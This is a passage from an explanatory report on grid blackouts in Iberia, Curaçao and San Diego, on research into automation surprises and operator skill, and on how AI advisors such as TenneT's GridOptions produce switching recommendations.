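But the simulation would have needed the right limits. The relay at RWE's end of the line was set to trip at a lower current than the one at E.ON's end, and E.ON's operators had not properly accounted for this. Software that had only E.ON's limits could have correctly predicted the 67-ampere rise and still shown the line as safe.

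### 28 April 2025: operators damp the oscillations

The Iberian blackout of 2025 began with problems that operators could manage and ended in a collapse far too fast for them to respond. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid companies, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, experts from two unaffected companies led the panel, and its final report came out in March 2026. The panel found many interacting causes. Voltage in Spain rose too fast, which caused generators to disconnect, and their disconnection raised the voltage further.

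Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes two oscillations, or regular swings in power and voltage, from 12:03 to 12:08 and from 12:19 to 12:22. The first had a frequency of 0.63 hertz, or one swing every 1.6 seconds. It was a forced oscillation, meaning that something kept driving it, and the panel traced it to the power electronics in one area of southern Spain. The second was a natural oscillation at 0.2 hertz, a well-known pattern in which large regions of the European grid swing against each other every five seconds.

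Both oscillations died down after operators in Spain and France followed a procedure their companies had agreed in advance. The operators reduced the power flowing from Spain to France, switched the direct-current link between the countries to a fixed flow, and reconnected lines inside southern Spain, according to ENTSO-E's early findings as quoted by S&P Global.

The same steps raised the voltage, because a lightly loaded line produces reactive power instead of absorbing it. Cutting exports reduced the power flowing through the lines, and reconnecting more lines left each one carrying even less.

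EPRI describes a further effect. Spain cut its exports by turning down wind and solar plants, which at that time ran at a fixed power factor, meaning that each plant absorbed reactive power in proportion to the ordinary power it produced, whatever the voltage. At a power factor of 0.98, the strongest absorption EPRI mentions, a plant absorbs about 0.2 megavars (the unit of reactive power) for each megawatt it produces. Turning it down by 500 megawatts therefore removes about 100 megavars of absorption, which raises the voltage just as the lines are carrying less power.

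Sources disagree on how well the procedure worked. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a slide deck from the panel's press briefing, says the measures successfully damped the oscillations. EPRI calls them relatively ineffective because it measured a damping ratio of 1% or less during four episodes that morning, below the 5% considered good practice. The damping ratio measures how quickly an oscillation dies away. An oscillation with a five-second period halves in size in about 11 seconds at 5%, but takes almost a minute at 1%.

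Each oscillation did stop after the operators acted, as ENTSO-E's panel found, but EPRI's figures show that the grid was still prone to the next one, and that since 11:00 the operators had been responding to the oscillations without fixing the underlying cause. EPRI also warns that a procedure designed for natural oscillations may not work on a forced one, where the remedy is to find the source and remove it.

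### The quiet minutes

From 12:22 to 12:32 little seemed to be wrong. The oscillations had subsided, and the voltage on the 400-kilovolt grid had settled below 420 kilovolts. Spain's rules allowed up to 435, whereas the limit in most of Europe is 420. But Spanish generators could disconnect above 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. The voltage could therefore be within the permitted range and almost high enough for power stations to disconnect.

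There had been warnings before the blackout. Six days earlier, the voltage in the south-west climbed by about 20 kilovolts in less than two minutes, passing 435 kilovolts, and some customers connected directly to the transmission grid tripped off. On the morning of the 28th, according to EPRI, the voltage moved by about 45 kilovolts in five minutes.

Operators had been trying to counter these swings. EPRI counts more than 100 manual switching actions that morning, mostly on lines and shunt reactors, the coils that lower the voltage. Operators switched one reactor in the south in or out six times in three hours. In one ten-minute period, they switched out 17 reactors, switched in five lines and twice changed the voltage target of a direct-current link.

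At that pace, operators change the grid faster than their tools reassess it. Contingency analysis typically runs every five to fifteen minutes, so after 24 actions in ten minutes the latest results are out of date, and the grid could be in danger without anyone in the control room knowing. EPRI doesn't know which tools Red Eléctrica's control room had or what they showed that day, so this is a general warning and not a finding about the company.

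The operators did know that the south was short of generators able to control voltage. EPRI listened to recordings of calls in which they mentioned the shortage to a distribution company. The night before, one of the two generators scheduled to control voltage in the south-west had dropped out, and Red Eléctrica had not replaced it. Across the country, fewer such generators were running than at any earlier time that year.

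In the same calls, the operators cited the market's merit order, which ranks power stations by price, as an obstacle to getting more stations. The recordings don't show whether they believed they were allowed to override it. EPRI asks why nobody started hydroelectric plants, many of which can be running within minutes, and notes that the public reports discuss only gas plants, which were too slow to start. If the operators saw the problem but doubted their right to spend money on it, better advice would not have been enough without a clear rule that they could act on it.

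### From 12:32:00 to the collapse

The last phase took less than a minute and a half.

| Time | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points as large wind and solar plants reduce output by about 500 MW | |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips and disconnects 355 MW of generation | 57 seconds |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz | 19 seconds |
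| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW starts to disconnect in several provinces | 1 second |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe | 2 seconds |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect | 2 seconds |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects and the grid collapses | 3 seconds |

Synchronism means all the generators on a grid turn in step. Once one region drifts out of step, the lines connecting it to its neighbours have to disconnect.

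No major component failed in the first 57 seconds. The 500 megawatts came from plants changing their output, and another 208 megawatts came from smaller wind and solar units that ramped down or disconnected for reasons the panel could not establish. Demand on the local distribution grids also rose by about 317 megawatts, partly because rooftop solar panels switched off automatically when the voltage got too high. Neither the control room nor the local companies could see most of those panels.

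After that the gaps shrank to 19 seconds and then to one. The simple formula for random failures leaves out this pattern. Each group of generators that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss raised the voltage and pushed the next group over its limit.

The duration also affects how the event appears in the official statistics. According to the panel's section on the European incident scale, reproduced in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), voltage in Spain was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds. The scale counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, so it records no high-voltage violation in Spain for Europe's first blackout from overvoltage. Any alarm or AI advisor that waited for the same threshold would not have warned operators before the grid collapsed.

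### Why the reactors stayed off

Spain had equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but about 42% of its shunt reactor capacity was disconnected at 12:32, according to ENTSO-E's panel. This was partly because operators had switched reactors off during the oscillations, when the voltage dipped too low.

In Spain, operators switch these reactors by hand from the control room. They have to notice that the voltage is rising, decide that it won't settle by itself, choose a reactor in the right place, send the command, and see the effect before choosing the next one. If all this took 20 seconds per reactor, which is only a guess, an operator who started at 12:32:00 would have connected two before the Granada transformer tripped. But nobody could have known at 12:32:00 that this rise differed from the many others that morning.

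Blaming the operators for not connecting every reactor beforehand would be unfair. They had been connecting reactors, and the panel found that this helped stabilise the voltage until 12:32. But there had just been two oscillations, and if a third had lowered the voltage again, having too many reactors connected would have made the drop worse.

Elsewhere, some of this switching is automatic. EPRI reports that RTE, the French grid company, has automatic switching on about half of its comparable equipment. In Sweden in 2022, 35 reactors and capacitors switched automatically in quick succession in response to a fault that lasted seven seconds. Voltage briefly went both too low and too high, but the grid did not collapse. The controllers there are simple local devices that respond to measured voltage, and engineers have to coordinate them carefully so that they don't switch back and forth against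 one another.

Accounts differ on how strongly ENTSO-E's panel recommended automating shunt reactors. According to Power Magazine's summary, grid companies should replace manual activation of the reactors with automatic control. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) more cautiously reports that companies should analyse approaches to such situations in detail and consider a common European approach where appropriate. The panel's slides list slow manual switching among the causes, but their short list of recommendations doesn't mention automating the reactors. The finding that people were too slow is therefore firmer than any recommendation to replace them, and the panel describes all its recommendations as voluntary.

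Reactors are also limited because each is either on or off. In its own report on the blackout, Red Eléctrica (2025) stated that its reactors and capacitors had worked correctly, but that such static equipment could not make up for generators that failed to adjust continuously to the voltage, which the rules required some of them to do. Spain has since extended that duty. Acosta (2026) reported in *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón* that, by late October 2026, 15 gigawatts of renewable plants had qualified to help control voltage, out of 32.5 gigawatts that could. Five of the 15 had joined in the previous three months. These plants respond automatically, so no one in the control room has to approve each adjustment.

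### Automatic defences built for another event

Machines were already acting throughout the collapse and didn't stop it, so the speed of an event isn't enough reason to leave it to them.

Spain and Portugal both had automatic defence plans, which respond to falling frequency by disconnecting pumps and then blocks of customers. On 28 April these plans activated as designed, and the panel confirmed that they met the requirements. They failed because the danger came from high voltage. Disconnecting customers relieves a shortage of power, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which raises the voltage. EPRI thinks the disconnections may have made the overvoltage worse.

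The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The panel also used simulations to test a common explanation of the blackout, that a grid with so much solar power had too little inertia. Inertia is the resistance of heavy spinning generators to changes in speed, and it is the usual protection against frequency trouble. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, from the British energy research centre UKERC, quotes the panel's conclusion that even "significantly higher inertia values" would not have kept Spain in step with Europe.

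The cascade also consisted of automatic actions that no person decided on at the time. Overvoltage protection disconnected the Granada transformer and many of the generators. Some devices were set to trip at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and some tripped without the short delay that would have let a brief peak pass. Each disconnection made sense for protecting one plant's equipment, or at least given its settings, but together they caused the grid to collapse.

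A fast automatic response helps little if engineers designed it for a different event. The panel wants defence plans that also react to fast changes in voltage. These plans will still cover only the dangers their designers have thought of, and the 2025 blackout was of a type that ENTSO-E's members had never seen.

### Red Eléctrica's reply

In its response to the final report, Red Eléctrica (2026) maintained that it "did not fail" and had complied with the rules before, during and after the blackout. It interprets the panel's conclusions as confirming its own June 2025 report. A year after the blackout, Red Eléctrica (2026) repeated that no action or breach on its part had led to the collapse.

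The big utilities disagree. Marina Serrano, the president of their association, argued in June 2026 that REE had run the grid with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation (large spinning generators) and had ignored repeated warnings about voltage, according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026).

The panel's findings partly support each side. Some conventional generators supplied less voltage support than the rules required, and many protection settings were wrong, which supports Red Eléctrica. The manual reactors and the wide voltage range support the other side, because they were features of how the Spanish grid was run and regulated. The panel stated that it did not intend to assign liability, so the lack of a verdict against Red Eléctrica does not clear it of responsibility.

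Red Eléctrica (2025) explained that its daily calculations had assumed, as usual, that all generators would meet their obligations. On 28 April some did not, so the grid was less safe than the calculations indicated.

### Where an advisor could have mattered

The panel investigated the grid, not AI advisors, so any view of where an advisor might have helped is an inference from the timeline. That inference depends on how much time each phase allowed.

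An AI advisor would have had the most room to help in the hours before noon. It could have compared the voltage swings with those of 22 April, noted how few generators were controlling voltage, and listed the hydroelectric plants that could start quickly. Conventional software could have done much of this too. But the operators already knew they were short of generators to control voltage, so the benefit would have depended on whether they felt entitled to act on the list.

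Operators had minutes to act between 12:03 and 12:22. A useful advisor would have identified the first oscillation as forced and shown which area it came from. When EPRI later ran a program on the recorded data, it placed the source of the oscillations near Mérida, in the south-west, though EPRI treats the result as only indicative. An advisor could also have simulated the damping steps and shown how far they would raise the voltage, so that operators could prepare reactors and generators to lower it. As with the busbar decision in 2006, a computer could have calculated a side effect that people under pressure could easily underestimate.

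The quiet minutes after 12:22 were probably the last good opportunity to act. Ten minutes is enough for an operator to read a warning, check it and order several changes. The advisor would have had to warn that the remaining margin was too small while the grid was still inside all its limits.

Whether it would have done so depends on its model of the grid. If it had assumed, like Red Eléctrica's daily calculations, that generators stay connected up to the voltages in the rules, it might well have reported no problem. EPRI describes a similar failure in Brazil in 2023, when the models behind the operators' tools misrepresented how wind and solar plants would behave. The operators didn't know they were running a risk, and when one line tripped, about 30 million people lost power. An advisor with a wrong model would have quickly and confidently confirmed the Spanish operators' mistaken belief.

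The 57 seconds from 12:32:00 are a borderline case. Software could have spotted the rise within a few seconds and proposed a group of reactors to switch, and an alert operator could have approved the whole group with one command. But the operator would have had perhaps half a minute to read and judge the proposal, so approval would have been close to a reflex. If a company wants reactors to switch in such a case, it makes more sense for people to approve the action and its limits in advance and let a controller carry it out.

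After the Granada transformer tripped at 12:32:57, only automatic action could have made a difference, because an operator had 19 seconds until the next large loss and one more second until the one after that. A language model that took ten seconds to write an explanation would have used about half of that time before the operator could read it. The automatic action would also have had to lower the voltage quickly, for example by connecting reactors or by making generators and large batteries absorb more reactive power.

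## When automation does what the operator did not expect

A grid depends on automatic controls when there are only seconds to act. Grid operators have to work alongside these controls, so they need to know roughly what the controls will do. Researchers call it an automation surprise when automation does something its user didn't expect, or fails to do something the user expected. The idea comes from aviation, where pilots of newly automated airliners could not always tell what their autopilots were doing.

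### What pilots asked about their autopilots

*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) examines pilots' experience with the flight management system, the computer that flies an airliner along a programmed route, and reports an experiment on how well pilots understood it. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) combines findings from simulators, surveys, incident reports and conversations with crews. Pilots describing incidents kept asking questions like "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?"

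A mode is a setting that determines what the automation controls and how it interprets a command. Mode confusion happens when the user thinks the automation is in one mode but it is in another. On early Airbus A320s, for example, pilots used the same knob to set either the angle of a descent or its rate. The display showed 3.3 for an angle of 3.3 degrees and 33 for 3,300 feet a minute. At a typical approach speed, the second is about four times as steep as the first.

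This can happen even when the user makes no mistake. Automation can also change modes indirectly, because of its internal logic, sensor readings, or the way it interprets a command. A pilot may request one change and trigger a second, or the mode may change without any request because of a condition that no display shows.

Woods and Sarter found that crews rarely noticed from their instruments that the automation was doing something unexpected. They usually noticed only when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying past the point where it should have begun to descend. By then there may be too little time to recover.

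They concluded that surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide:

- the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction from a person;
- the person's understanding of how it works has gaps;
- the automation gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

Most surprises end harmlessly because skilled people catch them. But a minor problem can "go sour", as Woods and Sarter put it, when people and automation together turn it into an accident through a series of small misunderstandings. Working out what the computer is doing also adds to people's workload when an unusual, fast-moving event already requires more attention and communication.

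Woods and Sarter attributed such cases to a failure of coordination between people and automation. They rejected both the complaint that there was simply too much automation and the answer designers tended to give, that the system had "performed as designed" and the humans had been erratic. Their evidence is good for identifying the kinds of surprise that occur but not for estimating how often they occur, since much of it consists of remarks and incidents that people chose to report.

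### Curaçao: one command, two changes

The Caribbean island of Curaçao lost all its power at 2:51 a.m. on 27 August 2025. The utility, Aqualectra, finished restoring it at 1:08 a.m. the next day, more than 22 hours later, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Aqualectra Explains Cause of Island-Wide Blackout and Outlines Next Steps* (2025).

The consultancy DNV investigated, and the island's regulator then commissioned a review of DNV's work from Laborelec, an engineering company in the ENGIE group. Curaçao Chronicle's *Report Reveals Chain of Events Behind Curaçao’s August 2025 Blackout* gives the review's sequence of events:

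1. The output of the island's wind turbines changed sharply, which changed the grid's frequency.
2. Generating units at the Dokweg power plant responded by increasing their output.
3. One unit reached its temperature limits and automatically reduced its output. This happened five times in succession.
4. The operator switched that unit from droop control to constant active power.
5. The same change of mode also fixed the unit's power factor. The unit stopped supporting the voltage, and because its reactive power setting was wrong for the situation, it began to upset the island's reactive power balance.

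Droop control makes a generator produce more when the grid's frequency falls and less when it rises. The usual formula is

change in output = rated output × (fall in frequency / normal frequency) / droop.

Suppose a 10-megawatt unit on a 50-hertz grid has a droop of 5%. If the frequency falls by 0.25 hertz, which is 0.5%, the unit adds 10 × 0.005 / 0.05 = 1 megawatt. This normally helps, because all the units share the work of replacing lost power. But a unit that is already too hot can get stuck in a loop in which droop control raises its output and temperature protection lowers it again. The operator at Dokweg was probably looking at such a loop.

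Constant active power breaks the loop by holding the unit's output in megawatts steady regardless of frequency. It made sense as a remedy for the overheating, and Laborelec judged the intervention understandable in the circumstances.

The other half of the change caused the trouble. A generator that controls voltage supplies more reactive power when the voltage sags, but one running at a constant power factor doesn't respond to the voltage at all. EPRI (2025) noted that most of Spain's renewable plants were running this way before the Iberian blackout. That was the normal arrangement in Spain, whereas the operator on Curaçao caused it by accident while trying to fix something else.

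The review named the unclear procedure for changing modes and the engines' internal control logic as major contributors to the blackout. By the time Laborelec visited Dokweg, Aqualectra had updated the procedure and displayed it for the operators, and had modified the logic that runs when someone switches modes.

The new logic is probably the more important of the two changes, because a procedure helps only if the operator remembers it or has time to read it while an engine keeps cutting its own output. If a command changes only what its name suggests, the operator has less to remember.

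The mode change wasn't the only cause. Laborelec also thought a new battery system would "very likely" have prevented the blackout if it had been fully in service, because it can respond quickly to changes in frequency and help with voltage. Laborelec recommended more tests of the equipment that regulates the diesel generators' voltage, and better coordination between limiters and protection. Reactive power was a problem again during the recovery, which succeeded only on the eighth attempt, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Seven Failed Attempts to Restore Power Expose Weaknesses After 2025 Curaçao Blackout* (2026).

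The regulator described the blackout as an unfortunate sequence of technical events, separate from the deficiencies found after earlier blackouts, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *RAC Says 2025 Island-Wide Blackout Was Separate From Earlier Technical Deficiencies* (2026). "Unfortunate" seems too mild for the mode change. The control logic linked the two settings, so anyone who switched modes under stress would have encountered the same problem, and a test on a quiet day could have revealed it.

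### San Diego: eleven minutes among strangers' machines

The operator on Curaçao gave the command that caused the surprise, but in the blackout of 8 September 2011 in Arizona, southern California and north-western Mexico, automatic schemes surprised people who hadn't touched them. Some of these people didn't know the schemes' settings. This account comes from the joint inquiry by NERC and the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), published as FERC and NERC (2012).

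The blackout began when a technician in Arizona, distracted by arranging help for a later task, skipped two steps in a switching procedure. The mistake tripped a 500-kilovolt line that carried power west towards San Diego. Under the N-1 rule, the grid should have withstood the loss of the line, which had tripped before without causing a blackout.

The power immediately took other routes. Most of it looped north and entered San Diego through Path 44, five lines running south from the San Onofre nuclear power station. Some of it flowed through the lower-voltage network of the Imperial Irrigation District (IID), a small utility in between. An automatic scheme at San Onofre would cut all five lines if their combined current stayed above 8,000 amperes.

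| Time | Event | Current on Path 44 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 15:27:39 | The 500-kilovolt line trips | 5,900 A |
| 15:28:16 | Two IID transformers overload and trip | 6,600 A |
| 15:32:10 | A third IID transformer trips | about 7,200 A, after a peak of 7,800 A |
| 15:35:40–15:37:41 | More transformers and a power plant trip | 7,800 A |
| 15:37:55 | An IID line trips | 8,400 A |
| 15:37:58 | A remedial action scheme trips 432 MW of generation | 9,500 A |
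| 15:38:02 | The same scheme trips the "S Line" between IID and San Diego | 8,700 A |
| 15:38:21 | The San Onofre scheme cuts Path 44 | 0 |

San Diego and its neighbours were now an island with far too little generation. Automatic load shedding disconnected up to three quarters of San Diego's demand within 1.3 seconds, but generators were tripping too, and the island collapsed. About 2.7 million customers lost power less than 11 minutes after the first line tripped.

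### What each control room could see

No control room had complete information. IID's operators saw flows change on their own network, but they could see only one or two substations into neighbouring grids, so they could not see that the Arizona line was out of service. The Mexican grid company didn't know about the line either. California's grid company, CAISO, could not see that IID's transformers had tripped.

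The regional reliability coordinator could see both the line and the transformers. Its operator phoned the Arizona company, which expected to have the line back within minutes, and then concentrated on the line. The company was wrong, because the voltages at the line's two ends had drifted too far out of step for the breaker to close. The company's operators had no display that showed this until they had re-energised the line from one end. The coordinator issued no instructions to anyone during the event.

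Some of the information the operators lacked was already on a computer. Forty-four minutes before the line tripped, IID's contingency analysis showed that if one of its two key transformers failed, the other would overload and trip. But the software had no audible alarm for this, and the operator didn't have the page with the results open. After the line tripped, both transformers went offline within 40 seconds.

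CAISO's operators noticed that Path 44 was overloaded. They were using a limit of 2,500 megawatts and believed they had 30 minutes to get back below it, so they called on power plants that needed 10 or 20 minutes to start. The San Onofre scheme used a different limit, 8,000 amperes (about 3,100 megawatts), which nobody in the control rooms was monitoring. It acted 26 seconds after the current passed that limit.

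San Diego's utility estimated that it could have disconnected about 240 megawatts of customers in two to two and a half minutes, but nobody told it to. That may not have been enough. If 3,100 megawatts corresponds to 8,000 amperes, disconnecting 240 megawatts would have cut the current by about 620 amperes, from the last reading of 8,700 to roughly 8,080. That is still just over the trigger, though the relay acts more slowly at lower currents, so the disconnection might have delayed it slightly.

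### Two schemes that did what their settings told them

The remedial action scheme on the S Line existed mainly to protect a transformer at IID's El Centro substation, but it measured the flow on the line rather than the load on the transformer. When the scheme acted, the transformer was carrying 38% of its normal rating, and its own protection would not have tripped it below 178%. The scheme tripped generators in Mexico that San Diego was relying on, so San Diego drew even more power through Path 44.

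In the inquiry's simulations, if the scheme had tripped only the line and left the generators running, the current on Path 44 would have settled at about 7,730 amperes, and San Diego would probably have kept its power, although IID would still have collapsed. If the scheme had done nothing, the current would have stayed above 8,000 amperes and San Onofre would have cut the lines anyway, so switching the automation off would not have saved San Diego. IID had supplied the settings without studying how they would interact with its other protection. The inquiry also questioned whether the scheme was still needed, since later construction had dealt with the problems it was built for.

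The scheme at San Onofre had never operated before. Its owner, Southern California Edison, classed it as a "safety net" for extreme events and believed it therefore did not need to be studied. As a result, nobody had worked out that cutting the lines would shut down both reactors at San Onofre and black out San Diego. The inquiry found that even if the scheme had operated by accident on an otherwise normal day, it could have caused a blackout whenever San Diego's demand was above about 3,500 megawatts, as it was for 851 hours in 2010.

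All three of Woods and Sarter's conditions were present. The schemes acted without an instruction, the people affected by them didn't know how they would behave, and no alarm warned that the San Onofre scheme was about to act. Operators trained on the 8,000-ampere limit might have shed load earlier, and according to the inquiry that could possibly have prevented the separation. But someone would first have had to study the scheme and tell the control rooms what it would do.

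### The ironies of automation

Supervising automation is also poor practice for taking over from it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this and several related problems the "ironies of automation". Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they couldn't work out how to automate, which are often the hardest. They also ask people to watch the machine for faults, although people are bad at watching for rare events over long periods.

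Operators' skills fade without use. Bainbridge worried that the first generation of automated plants relied on the skills of supervisors who had once done the work by hand, and that their successors would lack those skills. The more reliable the automation, the less practice operators get, and the more training they need for the rare times it fails.

The other is awareness of the present situation. Someone controlling a process by hand knows the latest readings, what they have just tried, what they expect to happen next and which options they have ruled out. This knowledge takes time to build, so a supervisor who has to take over suddenly doesn't have it.

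Grid operators recognise a dangerous pattern because they have dealt with similar ones. If an AI advisor diagnosed every routine overload and proposed the remedy, a new operator could spend years approving correct answers without learning to work one out. Trials with today's experienced operators would not reveal this problem, because those operators learned the job without the advisor. Such trials measure the software together with the operators' existing skills, so the results may look better than those the same software would produce ten years later.

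Training is the obvious remedy, but companies don't always pay for it. Woods and Sarter found that airlines under pressure tended to use better training methods to reach the same standard in less time. Some instructors taught a few basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest in service, and one instructor told pilots that the most important thing to learn about the automation was "when to click it off".

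### Better on ordinary days, worse when it fails

Experiments have tested whether more automation makes people worse at coping with its failures. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the view that it does. This is called the "lumberjack effect" because the taller the tree, the harder it falls, and "DOA" stands for degree of automation.

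The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis, led by Onnasch, of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked the versions in each experiment from less to more automated, then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely people's results followed that ranking. Tau is a correlation that runs from −1 (always the opposite order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (always the same order).

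| Measure | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 |
| Performance after it fails and the person takes over | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Perceived workload | −0.24 |

More automation was associated with better routine work but worse performance after a failure. The workload result fell just short of statistical significance. These figures measure how consistently the results moved in one direction, not by how much, so −0.34 doesn't mean that people performed a third worse after a failure.

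The harm seemed most likely to appear when automation went from helping people analyse information to choosing an action for them. An AI advisor that explains which line is in danger helps with analysis, whereas one that recommends a switching action has chosen the action. A company could regard both as "advice" and still be taking on quite different risks.

Researchers dispute whether the finding applies to real control rooms. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested for the trade-off with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and did not find it. Wickens and Onnasch's group replied that the experiment did not properly test the effect. In a separate exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that experiments can't be used in this way to predict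 performance in complex systems.

In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe et al. found strong support for automation in railway signalling. Workload fell as automation increased, in both normal and disrupted periods, and performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. But the automation was still working during those disruptions, so the study did not test what happens when it fails.

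None of these experiments put grid operators in charge of a grid, so the meta-analysis is a poor basis for predicting how bad the results will be when an AI advisor fails. It is still a good reason to test what happens in that case.

Even a known trade-off would not settle how much to automate. Suppose an advisor saves the operator three minutes each time it is right and loses them 20 each time it is wrong, because they have to discover the error and start again. On average it saves time as long as it is wrong in fewer than 3 / (3 + 20), or 13%, of cases. But if it is wrong when a second line is about to trip and the operator has 15 minutes to fix a critical violation, they will miss the deadline, however much time the advisor has saved on other days.

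### What changes when the automation has learned its behaviour

The S Line scheme followed a simple rule. It tripped generators when the flow towards IID passed 269 megawatts and tripped the line itself at 289. The rule was badly chosen and few people knew it, but anyone who looked it up could have predicted what the scheme would do. A system trained on data usually has no such rule to look up. Operators have to learn how it behaves by watching it, mostly on ordinary days, so they learn little about what it does in a rare emergency.

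Updates make it harder for operators to know what to expect from an AI advisor. When Aqualectra changed its control logic, engineers could describe the change and post a new procedure. Retraining a model can change its answers in many situations at once, and its developers may not be able to list those situations. An operator who has spent a year learning when to distrust the model then has to start again, possibly without realizing it. A company could reduce this risk by running the old and new versions on the same recorded emergencies and showing operators every case where the advice differs. It should also tell each shift which version is running.

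Unlike with the schemes of 2011, nothing happens with an AI advisor that only makes proposals until a person agrees. That removes the first of Woods and Sarter's three conditions. The other two remain, because an operator can approve a proposal without understanding everything it will do, just as the operator at Dokweg chose a sensible mode without expecting the second change.

Software can help by previewing each command before it goes out, listing every setting it will change and simulating the effect on the grid. For Curaçao, an on-screen notice that the unit would also stop supporting the voltage might have been enough. Designers can include such a preview without machine learning.

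In 2011 a useful preview would have had to include other companies' equipment and automatic schemes, with their real settings. The data for this were poor. Two models of the western grid differed by a factor of two in the impedance of IID's key transformers, which produced an error of about 16% in the transformers' calculated load.

The inquiry spent months on its own simulation and had the benefit of hindsight. The simulation followed the real event closely until the San Onofre scheme acted, but after that the existing models predicted neither the loss of the reactors nor the collapse of San Diego's grid. An analysis by San Diego's utility even indicated that automatic load shedding should have saved the grid. A preview based on those models would have been accurate for the first ten minutes but falsely reassuring about the last few seconds. A preview should therefore warn the operator when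 a proposed action brings the grid close to triggering an untested scheme, because the simulated result may be very unreliable once that scheme acts.

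## How AI advisors produce recommendations, and where the advice goes wrong

The kind of mistake that reaches a grid operator depends largely on how the AI advisor produces its recommendations. Some advisors search through thousands of possible plans and calculate the effect of each. Others learn by trial and error in a simulator. The newest use language models that call other software to do the calculations.

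### GridOptions: searching for a better layout

The Dutch company TenneT has a tool called GridOptions that looks for ways to relieve overloaded lines by changing the grid's topology, or how its lines and substations connect. These changes use busbar couplers, the switches that join two busbars inside a substation. Opening a coupler splits the substation in two and pushes power onto other routes.

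*Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) reports that switching of this kind is far cheaper than changing generators' output, and that managing congestion cost Germany €2.9 billion in 2024. But there are far too many combinations for a person to try, and operators can easily misjudge the effect of switching even one coupler, as E.ON's did in 2006.

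Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe the first version, which covers nine substations in a part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid with little spare capacity. It works as follows:

1. On the evening before, the software takes TenneT's grid model and its forecasts of generation and demand for the next day.
2. It calculates the power flows for every permitted layout at every time step, both with everything working and after each single failure. A permitted layout has at most three open couplers.
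3. It drops layouts that would overload a line at that time, and favours those that stay safe for many hours.
4. It treats the remaining layouts as points on a map, where each move from one time step to the next has a cost. The cost combines line loading, the amount of switching and the number of open couplers. A standard shortest-path method, Dijkstra's algorithm, finds the cheapest route through the day.
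5. It repeats this with many random weightings of the costs, which produces plans with different strengths.
6. It groups plans that use the same substations and keeps the best few from each group, usually 20 to 30 in all.
7. The commercial simulator that TenneT's operators already use recalculates these plans with the full equations.

This approach is called quality-diversity multi-objective optimisation. "Multi-objective" refers to the several costs, and "quality-diversity" refers to step 6, which keeps good plans that differ from one another instead of 30 versions of the same plan.

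The weights in step 5 strongly affect which plan the software recommends. In an invented example, the normal layout would load the worst line to 90%, 112% and 92% of its limit in three successive periods, and a split layout would load it to 98%, 94% and 97%. The normal layout is unsafe in the middle period, so the software has to use the split layout then. It scores each plan by adding up the loadings and a penalty for each switch, and chooses the plan with the lowest score.

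| Plan | Sum of loadings | Switches | Score at 2 points a switch | Score at 10 points a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, split, normal | 276 | 2 | 280 | 296 |
| Normal, split, split | 281 | 1 | 283 | 291 |
| Split throughout | 289 | 0 | 289 | 289 |

All three plans are safe, but the first ranks highest when switching costs little and the last ranks highest when it costs a lot. An advisor that showed only the top-ranked plan would settle a question of judgement before the operator saw any of the options.

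GridOptions avoids this by showing the plans side by side. For each hour, the operator sees the highest loading, the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers, so a plan's drawbacks appear next to its benefits. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) describe this as giving evidence for and against each option. They expect it to reduce both blind acceptance and blind rejection, but this needs to be tested with users.

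The published operating results are encouraging but limited. Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans often cut the loading of congested lines by 10–20% and compare well with the plans operators usually consider. They built the tool themselves, and they don't say how many days these figures cover.

TenneT's first deployment used a fixed shortlist of plans. Running the whole search every evening took too long, and a new set of unfamiliar plans each day would have overloaded the operators, who need to understand a plan thoroughly before using it. Instead, engineers ran the search on past days, went through new plans with the operators, and updated the list perhaps once a month. Only the final simulation and the display ran daily.

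Choosing from a list of plans that operators already knew made the tool less sophisticated but probably safer. Each day's simulation only had to show which plans suited the forecast. On an unusual day, however, the shortlist may contain nothing useful.

### What a search can miss

A simulator can reject a bad plan, but it can't show that a better plan exists. In *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) measured how much one search method missed, using real data from part of TenneT's grid on one very congested day. With the normal layout, the most heavily loaded line after a failure would have reached at least 100% of its limit in every hour of that day, with a peak of 144%.

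There were at least 19,590 possible layouts in each hour, and therefore more than 10^103 possible plans for the day. The team made an exact answer possible by grouping consecutive hours with the same layout into blocks. A plan with five switches has six blocks, and there are only

23! / (5! × 18!) = 33,649

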